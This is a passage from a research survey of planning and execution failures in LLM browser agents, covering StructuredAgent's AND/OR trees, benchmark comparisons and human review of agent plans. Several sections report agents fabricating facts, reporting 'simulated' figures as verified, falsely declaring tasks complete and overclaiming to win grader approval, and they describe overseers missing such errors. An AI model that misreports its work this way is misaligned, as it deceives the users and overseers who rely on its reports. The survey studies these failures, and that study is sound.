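Planning and execution are also harder to separate here than the experiment suggests. A human plan had about three subgoals and took about seven actions to carry out, so the agent still had to work out the steps within each subgoal. According to Aghzal and colleagues, 68% of the splits in the plain-language plans and 73% of those in the PDDL plans let the agent carry out a subgoal that it couldn't before. Some of the failures under the human plans therefore happened because the plan was too coarse for a weak model, even though they count as execution failures. But splitting a subgoal that was already compact could make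 things worse.

GPT-5 nano also graded the results, both for its own runs and for those of the other two models. The researchers checked 50 of its grades for subgoals and 50 for whole tasks, and agreed with 82% of the subgoal grades and 86% of the task grades. That level of agreement is high enough to show that most runs failed, but too low to distinguish 36% from, say, 40%.

### What one round of replanning changes

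If a subgoal still failed after several attempts, the agent could replan once, either continuing from the last subgoal that had worked or starting again with a new plan. Replanning substantially improved both subgoal completion and overall success with GPT-5 nano, but Gemini gained very little.

The better plans were less like the human ones. The share of matching steps fell from 60.6% to 56.1% in plain language and from 67.7% to 59.0% in PDDL, where missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Part of this drop may come from the method, because the model was told to list only the remaining steps when it continued an old plan, and a comparison with the full human plan would count the finished steps as missing. But the model had also seen the website by then and could plan for its actual menus and pages. Resemblance to a human plan is therefore a poor guide to whether a plan will work, much as Oota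 and colleagues found for ratings of plans.

Replanning also needs a failed subgoal to set it off, so it wouldn't have helped in the Super Bowl task.

### When the planner matters more than the searcher

*Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) varied the size of the models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its system answers questions, most of which need several linked facts. A planner splits the question into smaller ones and sends each to a searcher, which is given only that smaller question. The searcher looks for the answer in a fixed copy of Wikipedia and returns a report with evidence. The planner can then send out more questions, for up to four rounds, before a third model writes the final answer from the reports. The third model was the same in every run, so it couldn't cause differences between runs.

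These are the average shares of exactly correct answers on 3,869 questions from five test sets. The number in a Qwen3 model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Planner | Searcher | Exactly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-1.7B | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.8% |

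Replacing the smallest planner with DeepSeek added 11.3 percentage points when the searcher was the smallest model, while replacing the smallest searcher with DeepSeek added only 2.6 when DeepSeek was already the planner. Cai and colleagues conclude that decomposition is the bottleneck. After they trained the 1.7B model to search, mainly so that it would try again when its first search wasn't enough, it searched as well as DeepSeek.

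The contrast is real but a little smaller than it looks from the headline figures, because the 2.6-point gain from changing the searcher depends on the planner. The same change added 3.2 points with GLM-5.1, another strong planner. With Qwen3-14B, a weaker planner, the gain from a bigger searcher was 4.3 points, though that compares rows from two different experiments in the same study. Nobody tested the strongest searcher with the weakest planner.

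One failure shows that perfect searching does not always correct a bad decomposition. The task was to name the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. With DeepSeek as the planner, the system searched for Hugh's father, found Alexander Montgomerie, and then searched for Alexander's mother. The answer, Margaret Montgomerie, was correct.

With Qwen3-1.7B as the planner, the system looked up Hugh's mother instead, and the searcher correctly returned Anne Livingstone. The planner then had the searcher look up Anne's parents. The searcher's results were all accurate, but the system gave the wrong answer, Helenor Hay, who is presumably Hugh's grandmother on the other side of the family.

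Unlike in the Super Bowl case, where the agent never looked up the team, the agent here looked up everything and had a source for each fact. The mistake was in the question, so even a strict rule against using facts from memory would not have prevented it.

The planner's advantage may not come from decomposition alone. The planner also reads the reports, chooses the next question and decides when to stop, and a bigger model is likely to be better at all of these. It can also answer more questions from memory. Without searching, a DeepSeek model answered 36.7% of the questions exactly, compared with 18.6% for Qwen3-32B. Cai and colleagues dropped 256 questions that the planner had answered without a search, and they told it not to add guesses to its questions. But a planner that has partial information about the Montgomerie family can still detect that a report is about the wrong person. So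 the 11.3 points probably reflect a mixture of better decomposition and better memory, and the experiment can't separate them.

*Rethinking Decomposition* (2026), which studied an agent that turns questions into database queries, found little wrong with the decomposition itself. The agent broke questions into smaller ones, and people judged 96.9% of 258 such sub-questions valid. Errors arose later, for example when the agent combined valid parts into a query with the wrong overall meaning. Cai and colleagues' planner does some of that combining, so part of what they count as planning would not count as decomposition in the database study.

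*VReAct* (2026), a very small pilot, reports a failure much like the grandmother case. The agent got the first link in a chain wrong, and no check could detect the error because each partial answer was present, of the right type and backed by a source. Only one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. This is weak evidence of how often plans do harm, because the runs also differed in other ways and covered only a few questions.

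### Why the counts of planning errors differ so much

Other researchers leave the agent unchanged and label what went wrong in its failed runs. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a language model labelled 1,995 runs that GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet had failed. On web tasks, 74.9% of the failures were planning errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), several models labelled 6,967 individual mistakes from programming and computer-use tasks. Of these, 24.0% were mistakes in planning and 45.1% were mistakes in acting.

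Much of the gap comes from how the papers define errors. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* counts both bad decompositions and wrong single actions under a sound plan as "planning errors", including commands that crash because of a typo. In one of its examples, an agent has to find the comment with the most votes, but it doesn't switch the sorting from "New" to "Top" and picks a recent comment with few votes. Aghzal and colleagues' scheme would count this as an execution failure if the plan said "find the top-voted comment". The 74.9% therefore can't be compared with their 36.4% as if the two measured opposite things.

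The choice of web tasks also raises the share of planning errors. The researchers built longer tasks by combining WebArena tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time, so most of what could still go wrong was in putting the parts together. Aghzal and colleagues, by contrast, used tasks whose individual steps were often too hard for their models.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, planning errors made up 94.9% of failures on robot tasks. These tasks are an extreme case because the model only had to write a complete list of movements, which a simulator then carried out. On operating-system tasks, where the agent typed commands and read the results, planning errors made up 36.7% of failures.

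This mix of tasks also distorts the comparison between models. Planning errors made up 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's, but the breakdown by task has no Claude runs on robot or database tasks, where planning errors dominate. On the web tasks alone, planning errors made up more than 72% of each model's failures.

The answer also depends on whether researchers count mistakes or failed runs. An agent that clicks a dead button ten times makes ten execution mistakes, while an agent that pursues the wrong goal may make only one planning mistake, but both runs fail. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* warns that the most frequent mistakes aren't the ones that cause failure, and gives more weight to how rarely an agent catches its first error.

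*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead counts failures by the agent responsible, in systems where several agents share a task. Planners and coordinators caused 18% to 29% of failures, and agents that browse, edit code or otherwise act on the environment caused about half or more. Some of the failures in the second group may still be planning failures, because an agent that browses also makes small plans of its own.

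Some failures come from a mismatch between planning and execution rather than a weakness in either. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examined failures in simple grid games where one component sets subgoals and another moves. In 85.0% of the failures, the two components had incompatible representations of the game's current state. In 31.1%, the moves didn't pursue the assigned subgoal, and only 8.4% were due to weak planning or weak execution itself. These categories overlap. A browser agent could fail in the same way if its planner treated a filter as on when the page showed it was off.

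### Errors start early, and the evidence goes unused

A plan comes before the actions that depend on it, so the point at which an error enters a run is also a clue to whether the plan or its execution was at fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required web research, back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. In the 88 runs where they could compare positions, the fault entered a median of 18% of the way through, which would be around step 9 of a 50-step run. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

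A fault can occur early without being in the plan. The fault entered during planning or other deliberation in 24 runs and while the agent was carrying out an operation in 34. In another 13, it was there from the start, usually because a manager agent had passed its team a garbled version of the task. The remaining 24 faults arose while agents were interpreting or checking results, trying to recover, or finishing.

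By this count, deliberation accounts for about 25% of the failures. Wang and colleagues also considered whether returning the agent to the moment before the fault would have helped. In 56 runs (59%) it wouldn't have, because the problem lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, and the agent would have repeated it. The share of the 95 runs attributed to planning can therefore be low or high, depending on whether they are classified by when the fault appeared or by what would have had to change.

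The runs came with human labels too, marking the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In 37 of the 88 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin earlier than the human label, usually because the plan or a list of supposed facts already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step merely acted on it. Anyone who counts the later step will blame execution for an error that began in the plan. (Automatic methods for finding the responsible step face the same choice.)

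In 68 runs, or 72%, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, or 88%, no agent acted on this evidence. Usually the agents didn't mention it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on anyway. For example, an agent asked to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

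A deviation was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

Claude labelled the runs behind these figures, and no one has yet measured how well its labels agree with those of people reading the same runs, although its choice of origin was within one step of the earlier human label in 59% of cases. The study also covers only failed runs. Successful runs may contain plenty of contrary evidence too, which agents ignored without harm or which was wrong, so the 72% doesn't show how well contrary evidence predicts failure.

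The Super Bowl run would probably belong to the other 28%, because the agent had apparently seen no evidence against Washington. In that situation, the agent would have to gather new evidence, since reading the existing record more carefully wouldn't be enough.

### Do stronger models shift the problem to the plan?

The evidence is mixed on whether better models click the right buttons reliably enough to leave planning as the main weakness. Aghzal and colleagues tested only small models, which may well be why execution looks worse in their study. The searchers in Cai and colleagues' study had an easier job, with no menus, pop-ups or forms, and even a very small model could do it.

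In *DevicesWorld*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models on tasks that were much harder to execute. The tasks involve using several devices at once, for example to read an appointment on a phone, update a file on a computer and schedule a heater. GPT-5.5 completed 12.0% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10.5%, and UFO³, a system in which GPT-5.5 first divides the task into subtasks for each device, completed 12.5%.

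Across the five systems tested, 58.3% of the failed runs ended with the agent declaring that it had finished. In 45.1% of these runs, the largest share, the agent had produced a wrong result in the right place, such as a file with a missing field. The other failed runs ran out of steps or time, most often because the agent couldn't get the information it needed. So these stronger models still failed mainly in execution when the interfaces were hard enough.

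Of the false declarations by UFO³, the hierarchical system, 20.4% came from a required subgoal that it had never carried out, a substantially higher share than for the agents without a hierarchy. Sometimes the planner hadn't created a subtask for that subgoal. In other cases, an agent reported that a result was missing but ended its subtask anyway, and the planner counted the subtask as done. Since 56% of UFO³'s failed runs ended in a false declaration, omitted subgoals explain about $0.56 \times 0.204 = 11\%$ of all its failures. The systems also had different prompts and interfaces, so the hierarchy may not be the only reason for the higher share.

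### How often is a premise false?

The category closest to a false premise is "false assumption" in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. On web tasks, it accounts for 1.4% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 5.4% of Claude's. Together, the models failed 582 of 767 web runs, so between 8 and 31 runs received this label, or about 1% to 4% of all web runs. This is far below the 20% in the previous section's invented example.

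The true share is probably higher, because each failed run seems to have received only one label. If a model assumes the wrong city and therefore writes a wrong subgoal, the run could just as naturally be labeled a "planning error". The category also includes mistakes that aren't assumptions in the plan. In one example, an agent misread "126 records found" on a report about products as the total number of reviews.

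Wang and colleagues' results suggest a much bigger problem. In 25 of their 95 failed runs, or 26%, the failure began with a fabrication, meaning that an agent stated a fact or result it had never observed, or passed a made-up placeholder to a tool. The Super Bowl plan would probably count as one. The rate was 39% for CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles teams of agents with expert roles, but only 7% for Magentic-One, which has a dedicated web-browsing agent. The two systems worked on partly different tasks, so the browsing agent may not fully explain the gap.

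Researchers can also test plans directly, without waiting for a run to fail. In *SIMMER* (2026), six models wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks, and a simulated kitchen checked them. Depending on the model, 29% to 52% of the plans contained at least one latent failure, which caused no error during execution but made the result wrong or unsafe. Not all of these failures came from false premises, but they were silent errors in the plan itself, and they were far more common than one would expect from the web labels.

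The choice of tasks limits all these estimates. A plan can assume a fact only if the task depends on one, and few WebArena tasks require a lookup on a second site. Aghzal and colleagues also told their planner not to invent details and to find another action if an input was unknown. This rule should prevent some guesses, but it doesn't help when the model treats a wrong answer as known. A rate of 1% to 4% is likely to be much too low for an agent that mostly handles questions like the Super Bowl one, which require finding several facts before the first useful click.

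## Do AND/OR trees make browser agents more accurate?

In most published comparisons, StructuredAgent completes more tasks than AgentOccam, usually by 6 to 14 percentage points. But the lead disappears with one backbone model, and it is only one task when a person grades the answers. Most of the benefit comes from repair, and very little from OR nodes. The newest browser agents also do much better than StructuredAgent did on similar tests, and many of them have no explicit tree.

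### The tasks and the rival agents

Lobo and colleagues used four sets of tasks:

- WebArena uses copies of websites, and program code checks each result.
- WebArena-Verified Hard is a set of difficult tasks from the audited version of WebArena.
- WebVoyager sends agents to live websites such as BBC News and GitHub, often for fairly short tasks.
- The Amazon tasks, an easy set and 60 hard ones, ask for products that meet detailed requirements. One hard task is to recommend three pressure cookers under $100 with steel inner pots and a yogurt mode, each from a different brand.

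AgentOccam is the main baseline in these comparisons. Its model already writes and edits a plan, so the results mostly show the benefit of having code manage a tree instead of having the model manage its own plan. A second baseline, BasicClaudeAction, is a flat agent that gives Claude the full history of its actions.

### Gains on the shop and the forum, none on the map

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the backbone model, StructuredAgent completed 52.6% of 630 WebArena tasks, AgentOccam completed 46.4%, and BasicClaudeAction completed 31.0%. The table compares StructuredAgent and AgentOccam by site, and its last column is rounded to whole tasks.

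| Site | Tasks | StructuredAgent | AgentOccam | StructuredAgent's lead in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 192 | 52.8% | 38.0% | 28 |
| Reddit (the forum) | 114 | 72.6% | 60.1% | 14 |
| GitLab (code hosting) | 196 | 45.8% | 46.7% | −2 |
| Map | 128 | 45.0% | 46.3% | −2 |

StructuredAgent's whole lead over AgentOccam comes from the shop and forum sites. On the map and GitLab sites, it took more actions and more time than AgentOccam but completed slightly fewer tasks. Lobo and colleagues describe the longer runs on these two sites as systematic exploration that leads to higher overall success. The results for each site don't support this, because StructuredAgent's success was higher only on the shop and forum, where its runs were about as long as AgentOccam's.

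If every task counts as an independent trial, the 95% confidence intervals are 48.7% to 56.5% for StructuredAgent and 42.5% to 50.3% for AgentOccam, and the interval for the difference is about 1 to 12 points. WebArena's tasks come from a much smaller number of templates, though, and an agent that can handle one task from a template will often handle the others too. The 630 tasks therefore carry less information than 630 unrelated ones, which probably makes the interval for the difference a little too narrow.

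On WebArena-Verified Hard, StructuredAgent completed 91 of 255 tasks (35.7%) and AgentOccam completed 71 (27.8%). Lobo and colleagues test such differences by randomly shuffling the two agents' scores many times and counting how often StructuredAgent leads by at least as much. With these totals, that would happen in about 4% of shuffles, or about 7% if equally large leads for AgentOccam were also counted. So the lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

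Both agents failed all 48 tasks that need more than one website. This is surprising because a list of subgoals should help an agent carry a fact from one site to another. If either agent had a 10% chance of completing each of these tasks, it would fail all 48 only 0.6% of the time. The backbone model may have been too weak, or something in the set-up may have kept the agents from moving between sites, but we can't tell which from the scores alone. Without the 48 tasks, StructuredAgent's score would be 44% and AgentOccam's 34%.

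### Does the lead survive a change of model?

StructuredAgent's lead over AgentOccam nearly disappears when both use Kimi-K2, a model from Moonshot AI. On 281 WebArena tasks, StructuredAgent completed 40.1% and AgentOccam 39.9%. AgentOccam was ahead on the GitLab tasks, by 41.0% to 38.3%. A difference of 0.2 points can't confirm that the benefits carry over to other model families, although *From Human Problem-Solving to Hierarchical Planning-Based Web Agents* presents the Kimi-K2 experiment as confirmation.

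Lobo and colleagues attribute the poor result to Kimi-K2's difficulty with long inputs. This is plausible, because StructuredAgent's model has to process the whole tree and a full web page after nearly every action. If they are right, the tree helps only models that can handle such long inputs.

StructuredAgent kept its lead with a stronger Claude model. On the hard Amazon tasks, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised StructuredAgent from 35.6% to 46.7% and AgentOccam from 28.4% to 38.9%. BasicClaudeAction, the flat agent, stayed at 23.3%. Only the two agents that plan improved, which is good evidence for planning of some kind. But AgentOccam with the newer model also beat StructuredAgent with the older one, so upgrading the model helped more than switching to the tree.

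StructuredAgent completed 78.3% of the easier WebVoyager tasks, and AgentOccam completed 79.8%. A detailed plan helps little when the agent needs only a few clicks.

### Three model judges and one person

No program can check whether a recommended pressure cooker meets every requirement, so Lobo and colleagues had language models grade the Amazon answers. The next table shows the success rates they reported with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model.

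| Judge | Easy: StructuredAgent | Easy: AgentOccam | Hard: StructuredAgent | Hard: AgentOccam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 45.0% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 62.5% | 28.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.5% | 70.0% | 33.3% | 31.7% |
| Average | 83.3% | 69.2% | 35.6% | 28.4% |

StructuredAgent scored higher on both sets under all three judges, but the size of its lead varied. On the hard tasks, it led by seven tasks with Gemini as the judge and by only one with GPT-4.1. Adding Structured Memory, the table of candidate products, raised StructuredAgent's average on the hard tasks to 37.8% and lowered it on the easy ones to 78.3%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Structured Memory didn't help even on the hard tasks.

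In the current version of the paper, a person who wasn't an author also graded the 60 hard tasks, and judged that StructuredAgent had completed 34 (56.7%), AgentOccam 33 (55.0%) and BasicClaudeAction 24 (40.0%). The model judges ranked the agents in the same order, but a one-task difference is far too small to show that either StructuredAgent or AgentOccam is better.

The annotator received a description of the tree and every agent's full run, so the annotator wasn't blind to the design. The annotator also made mistakes. In the printer task described earlier, the annotator passed AgentOccam despite its unconfirmed claims and failed StructuredAgent, which had admitted that its printers fell short. Correcting this one verdict would make the result 34 to 32. The mistake also shows that an agent can score higher on a simple success rate by claiming too much.

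The model judges agreed with the annotator on 72% to 82% of StructuredAgent's runs and 68% to 75% of AgentOccam's. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gemini agreed with the annotator on 68.3% of AgentOccam's runs, but chance alone would produce about 49% agreement, so kappa is $(0.683 - 0.49)/(1 - 0.49) \approx 0.38$. The kappas for the two planning agents are modest, ranging from 0.38 to 0.64. Every judge had a higher kappa, 0.71, for BasicClaudeAction, perhaps because its failures were easier to see.

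StructuredAgent did slightly better on complete successes, but the judges found that AgentOccam satisfied a larger share of the requirements. GPT-4.1-mini put the shares at 90.8% for AgentOccam and 87.2% for StructuredAgent, Gemini at 84.8% and 82.1%, and Kimi-K2 at 87.8% and 81.5%.

Neither measure does much to detect false premises. Lobo and colleagues limit both the judges and the completion check to the requirements stated in the task, so an agent could recommend a product based on a false assumption about what the user owns and still count as successful. WebArena's evaluators are stricter in this respect because someone has already written the right answer.

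### Repair does most of the work

Lobo and colleagues tested which parts of the system matter by switching off repair, OR nodes, or both, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the backbone model. Gemini and Claude Opus judged the results. The first four rows show success rates in percent, and the last two show averages per task.

| | Full system | Repair only | OR nodes only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, judged by Gemini | 68.3 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 |
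| Easy tasks, judged by Opus | 67.5 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Hard tasks, judged by Gemini | 38.3 | 35.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Hard tasks, judged by Opus | 14.5 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| OR nodes, hard tasks | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Browser steps, hard tasks | 43 | 46 | 11 | 12 |

Lobo and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms contribute. The evidence for repair is good. The table allows eight comparisons between a version with repair and the same version without it (two sets of tasks, two judges, with and without OR nodes). Repair raised the success rate in all eight, by an average of 13 points.

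The same calculation for OR nodes gives an average gain of about half a point, but the judges disagreed. On the hard tasks, Gemini ranked the full system above the repair-only version, while Opus ranked it below. On the easy tasks, Opus ranked it above and Gemini ranked it below. The experiment is too small, and its judges too inconsistent, to show whether OR nodes help.

The comparison could hardly have shown otherwise, because the agent almost never wrote an OR node. The full system averaged 0.6 OR nodes per hard task, in trees with 80 nodes, and 0.2 per easy task. The "OR nodes only" version averaged 0.1 on both sets, as did the "neither" version, which wasn't supposed to have any. Those two versions were therefore almost the same agent, yet their scores differed by up to 5 points, so differences of that size between the other versions may also be noise.

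OR nodes are scarce partly because the expansion prompt recommends them only where failure is likely. Repair also makes them less necessary. If the price box in the coffee-filter task is broken, for example, the model can add "sort by price" during the repair. The agent then tries the same two strategies as it would under an OR node, but the model generates the second only after the first has failed. By then the model has information about the page and the failure, so its second strategy may well be better than one planned in advance.

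On hard tasks, the versions with repair took about four times as many browser steps as those without, which makes the benefit of repair harder to interpret. An agent that can't repair its plan tends to stop after a failure, so some of the 13 points may come simply from continuing to work. A flat agent told to keep trying might get part of the same benefit. The experiment didn't include such an agent, and all four versions kept their AND nodes, so it doesn't measure the value of the tree itself.

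On the hard tasks, even the full system's repair attempts restored the failed node only 37% of the time, and the agent pruned 29 of its 80 nodes on average.

### Do other kinds of plan help?

Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, studied tasks that agents can't do without a plan. They ran a flat agent five times with each of five models on each of 381 WebArena tasks, and kept the 158 that it failed all 25 times. They then had one model write a plan from the task and a screenshot of the first page, and another model carry it out. They also tested an agent that wrote a new plan at every step.

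Together, the planning agents completed 45 of the 158 tasks at least once. Zambrano and colleagues credit the plans with all of these successes because the flat agent completed none of these tasks. But the researchers ran 39 combinations of model and plan format five times each, so the planning agents had 195 attempts at each task, while the flat agent had 25. If every attempt at a task had a 1% chance of success, with or without a plan, an agent would fail all 25 attempts 78% of the time, but would succeed at least once in 195 attempts 86% of the time. The flat agent would therefore probably have completed some of the 45 tasks if it had been given more attempts.

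Individual combinations did much worse. Each completed between 2.5% and 10.7% of the tasks at least once in five runs. On the tasks it completed at least once, the best combination succeeded in 47% of its runs, so about 5% of all its runs succeeded ($0.107 \times 0.47$). Plans may have made some hard tasks possible, but agents still didn't complete them reliably.

Planning can help more on longer tasks. *WebDART* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that divides a task into parts and revises the division as it goes. The agent beat the best earlier agents by up to 13.7 points on WebChoreArena, a benchmark of tedious web tasks, but only matched them on the easier WebArena tasks. StructuredAgent's results on Amazon and WebVoyager show a similar pattern.

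The details of an agent's design can matter more than whether it searches a tree. *WebOperator* (2025) describes an agent that searches a tree of browser actions and completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o. He and colleagues' Branch-and-Browse agent also searches a tree, but completed 35.8% with the same model.

### Browser agents at the end of 2026

Zhou and colleagues reported in 2023 that the first GPT-4 agent on WebArena completed 14.4% of the tasks, while people completed 78.2%. Agents have since closed most of that gap. The following scores come mainly from a ranking kept by Steel, a company that sells browser infrastructure for agents. The agents' developers reported many of these scores themselves.

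| Agent | Main backbone model | How it plans | WebArena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebTactix | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Searches a tree of visited pages | 74.3% |
| OpAgent | Gemini 3 Pro | Has a separate planner and reflector | 71.6% |
| Claude Code with GBOX tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Leaves planning to the model | 68.0% |
| Plan-MCTS | GPT-5-mini | Searches a tree of partial plans | 55.3% |
| WebOperator | GPT-4o | Searches a tree of actions | 54.6% |
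| StructuredAgent (630 tasks) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AND/OR tree | 52.6% |

A tree-based agent is at the top, and its backbone model is far from the newest. That is a point in favour of trees, though WebTactix's tree is quite different from StructuredAgent's. According to *WebTactix*, the project's own page, each node is a page the agent has visited, and each edge is a plan for what to do next. The agent opens several branches in parallel tabs, writes a factual summary of each, and picks the most promising. It can also return to a branch it passed over earlier. It therefore gets its alternatives from pages it has actually looked at, while an OR node lists strategies that the model expects to work. (The 74.3% leaves out 13 tasks without a valid result. Counting them as failures would make it 73.2%.)

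But the third agent in the table has no planning tree, and it outscored several that have one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent designs, concludes that the systems scoring above 70% combine strong models with specialized structure, including search and memory, and attributes their scores to the combination. That seems right. No two rows of the table differ only in whether the agent has a tree, so the table can't show how much a tree improves accuracy.

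The newest models do well with much less structure. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from a Shanghai company, reports results on all 812 WebArena-Verified tasks, with at most 100 steps per task. GPT-6 Astra completed 71.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 70.3%, and the company's NorthCUA-Pro completed 73.9%. NorthCUA agents use a ReAct-style loop with a task memory and no AND/OR tree. Even the smallest, with 9 billion parameters, completed 67.2%. These scores aren't directly comparable with StructuredAgent's 35.7%, which comes from the hard tasks only, but they make it difficult to argue that a browser agent needs an AND/OR tree to be accurate on WebArena.

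NorthCUA uses a tree during training. For tasks that its agents couldn't complete in one go, a planner divided the work into milestones, each with a check. When an attempt passed a check, the system saved the state of the software and started several new attempts from there. The milestones work like the children of an AND node, and the competing attempts work like the alternatives under an OR node. A path that passed the final test became a training example for the model. The planner could read the code that would judge the finished task, so it had a reliable source for what each milestone should achieve. An agent working for a user has no comparable source for correcting a false premise.

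Short tasks on live websites are close to solved. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that several current agents complete about 85% to 90% of the WebVoyager tasks that still work, and credits designs that separate planning, execution and memory. Steel lists a top score of 98.5%. Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 real websites, is harder. *WebChallenger* (2026) presents an agent that explores each site once in advance and builds a reusable map of its pages. Using older open-weight models, the agent completed 51.0% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks in human evaluation.

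### The tasks where structure may still matter

Simple loops do much worse on newer and less familiar tasks. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 new tasks for 20 web applications modelled on services such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb. Two coding agents, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3% of them. A plain ReAct agent, tested with eight models, completed at most 30.3%.

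Those eight didn't include the newest models, but one comparison keeps the model nearly constant. On tasks that involve only text and images, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 26.2% in the ReAct agent and 47.5% in OpenCode, another coding agent. The 21-point gap suggests that the program around the model still matters a great deal, but not that it has to be an AND/OR tree, since the coding agents leave the model to organize its own work with general-purpose tools. Kerboua and colleagues warn that they generally can't separate the effects of model and program in their results, and that 50 browser actions can involve very different amounts of computation.

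Tasks that span several sites remain the clearest weakness. In WebArena-Pro, Claude Code completed 65.7% of single-site tasks and 55.2% of multi-site tasks, while Codex dropped from 67.2% to 52.1%. The gap is wider on WebArena-Verified, where NorthCUA-Pro completed 583 of 764 single-site tasks (76.3%) but only 17 of 48 multi-site tasks (35.4%), according to the *NorthCUA Technical Report*.

WebTactix completed 26 of the 48 cross-site tasks in the original WebArena, with an older and more general model. This is only weak evidence that searching a tree helps an agent work across sites, because the two benchmarks check answers differently and a difference of nine tasks is small. There is no such evidence for AND/OR trees, because StructuredAgent completed none of these tasks and nobody has published a run with a current model. The Super Bowl route is probably one of the cross-site tasks, since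 it needs an encyclopedia as well as a map.

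## What can catch a false premise before the answer is given?

Catching the wrong city in the Super Bowl task requires comparing "Washington, DC" with a source outside the model's memory. A person watching the plan, an extra lookup in the plan, or a second agent that checks the finished answer can do this, but none of them is reliable. In published tests, people often missed half or more of an agent's errors, and a checking agent called DeepVerifier missed more than a quarter of the wrong answers it checked. Merely rereading the agent's notes, or confirming that it typed what it meant to type, offers little protection against this kind of error.

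### Can a person spot it in the plan?

Lobo and colleagues show a second run of the Super Bowl task in which a person corrects the first level of the tree. The agent now looks up the 1980 champions and their home city, then the 1991 champions and theirs, before returning to OpenStreetMap, and it reports the correct route. An operator can add subgoals like these at any level of the tree before the agent continues.

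A person can catch the false premise without knowing who won, by noticing that the plan includes two cities that aren't in the user's question and has no step for finding them. This is fairly easy to see for anyone who looks for it, because the first level has only four subgoals. But Lobo and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and don't measure how often people would notice.

Studies of other agents suggest that people reviewing a plan would often miss a false premise. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it ran. Editing helped when the plan was flawed, but it also took mental effort, and on some tasks it made the plan worse. Plausible plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong.

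In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people supervising Magentic-UI, a browser agent whose users can edit its plan and take over the browser. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed.

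In the second study, participants judged finished runs with three different summaries of what the agent had done.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The list did best, which makes sense because it shows readers the agent's assumptions. But each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, as the four-step Super Bowl plan does.

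The third study tested an improved version of the list against Magentic-UI's ordinary display, this time with balanced tasks. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. With the list, they found errors about 40 seconds faster, but those who missed an error were more confident in their verdict (4.8 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale). The list may have raised their confidence because it repeated the agent's claims. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the list showed a green tick.

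More checking helps only if it tests the assumption that is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced a planted error that passed all the visible tests. Participants fixed the error in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond running the required tests, but in 23 of these the check was generic, such as rerunning the example provided. One planted error made a billing program ignore refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In the Super Bowl task, the generic check is to enter the same two cities into another map, but only looking up the champions would reveal the error.

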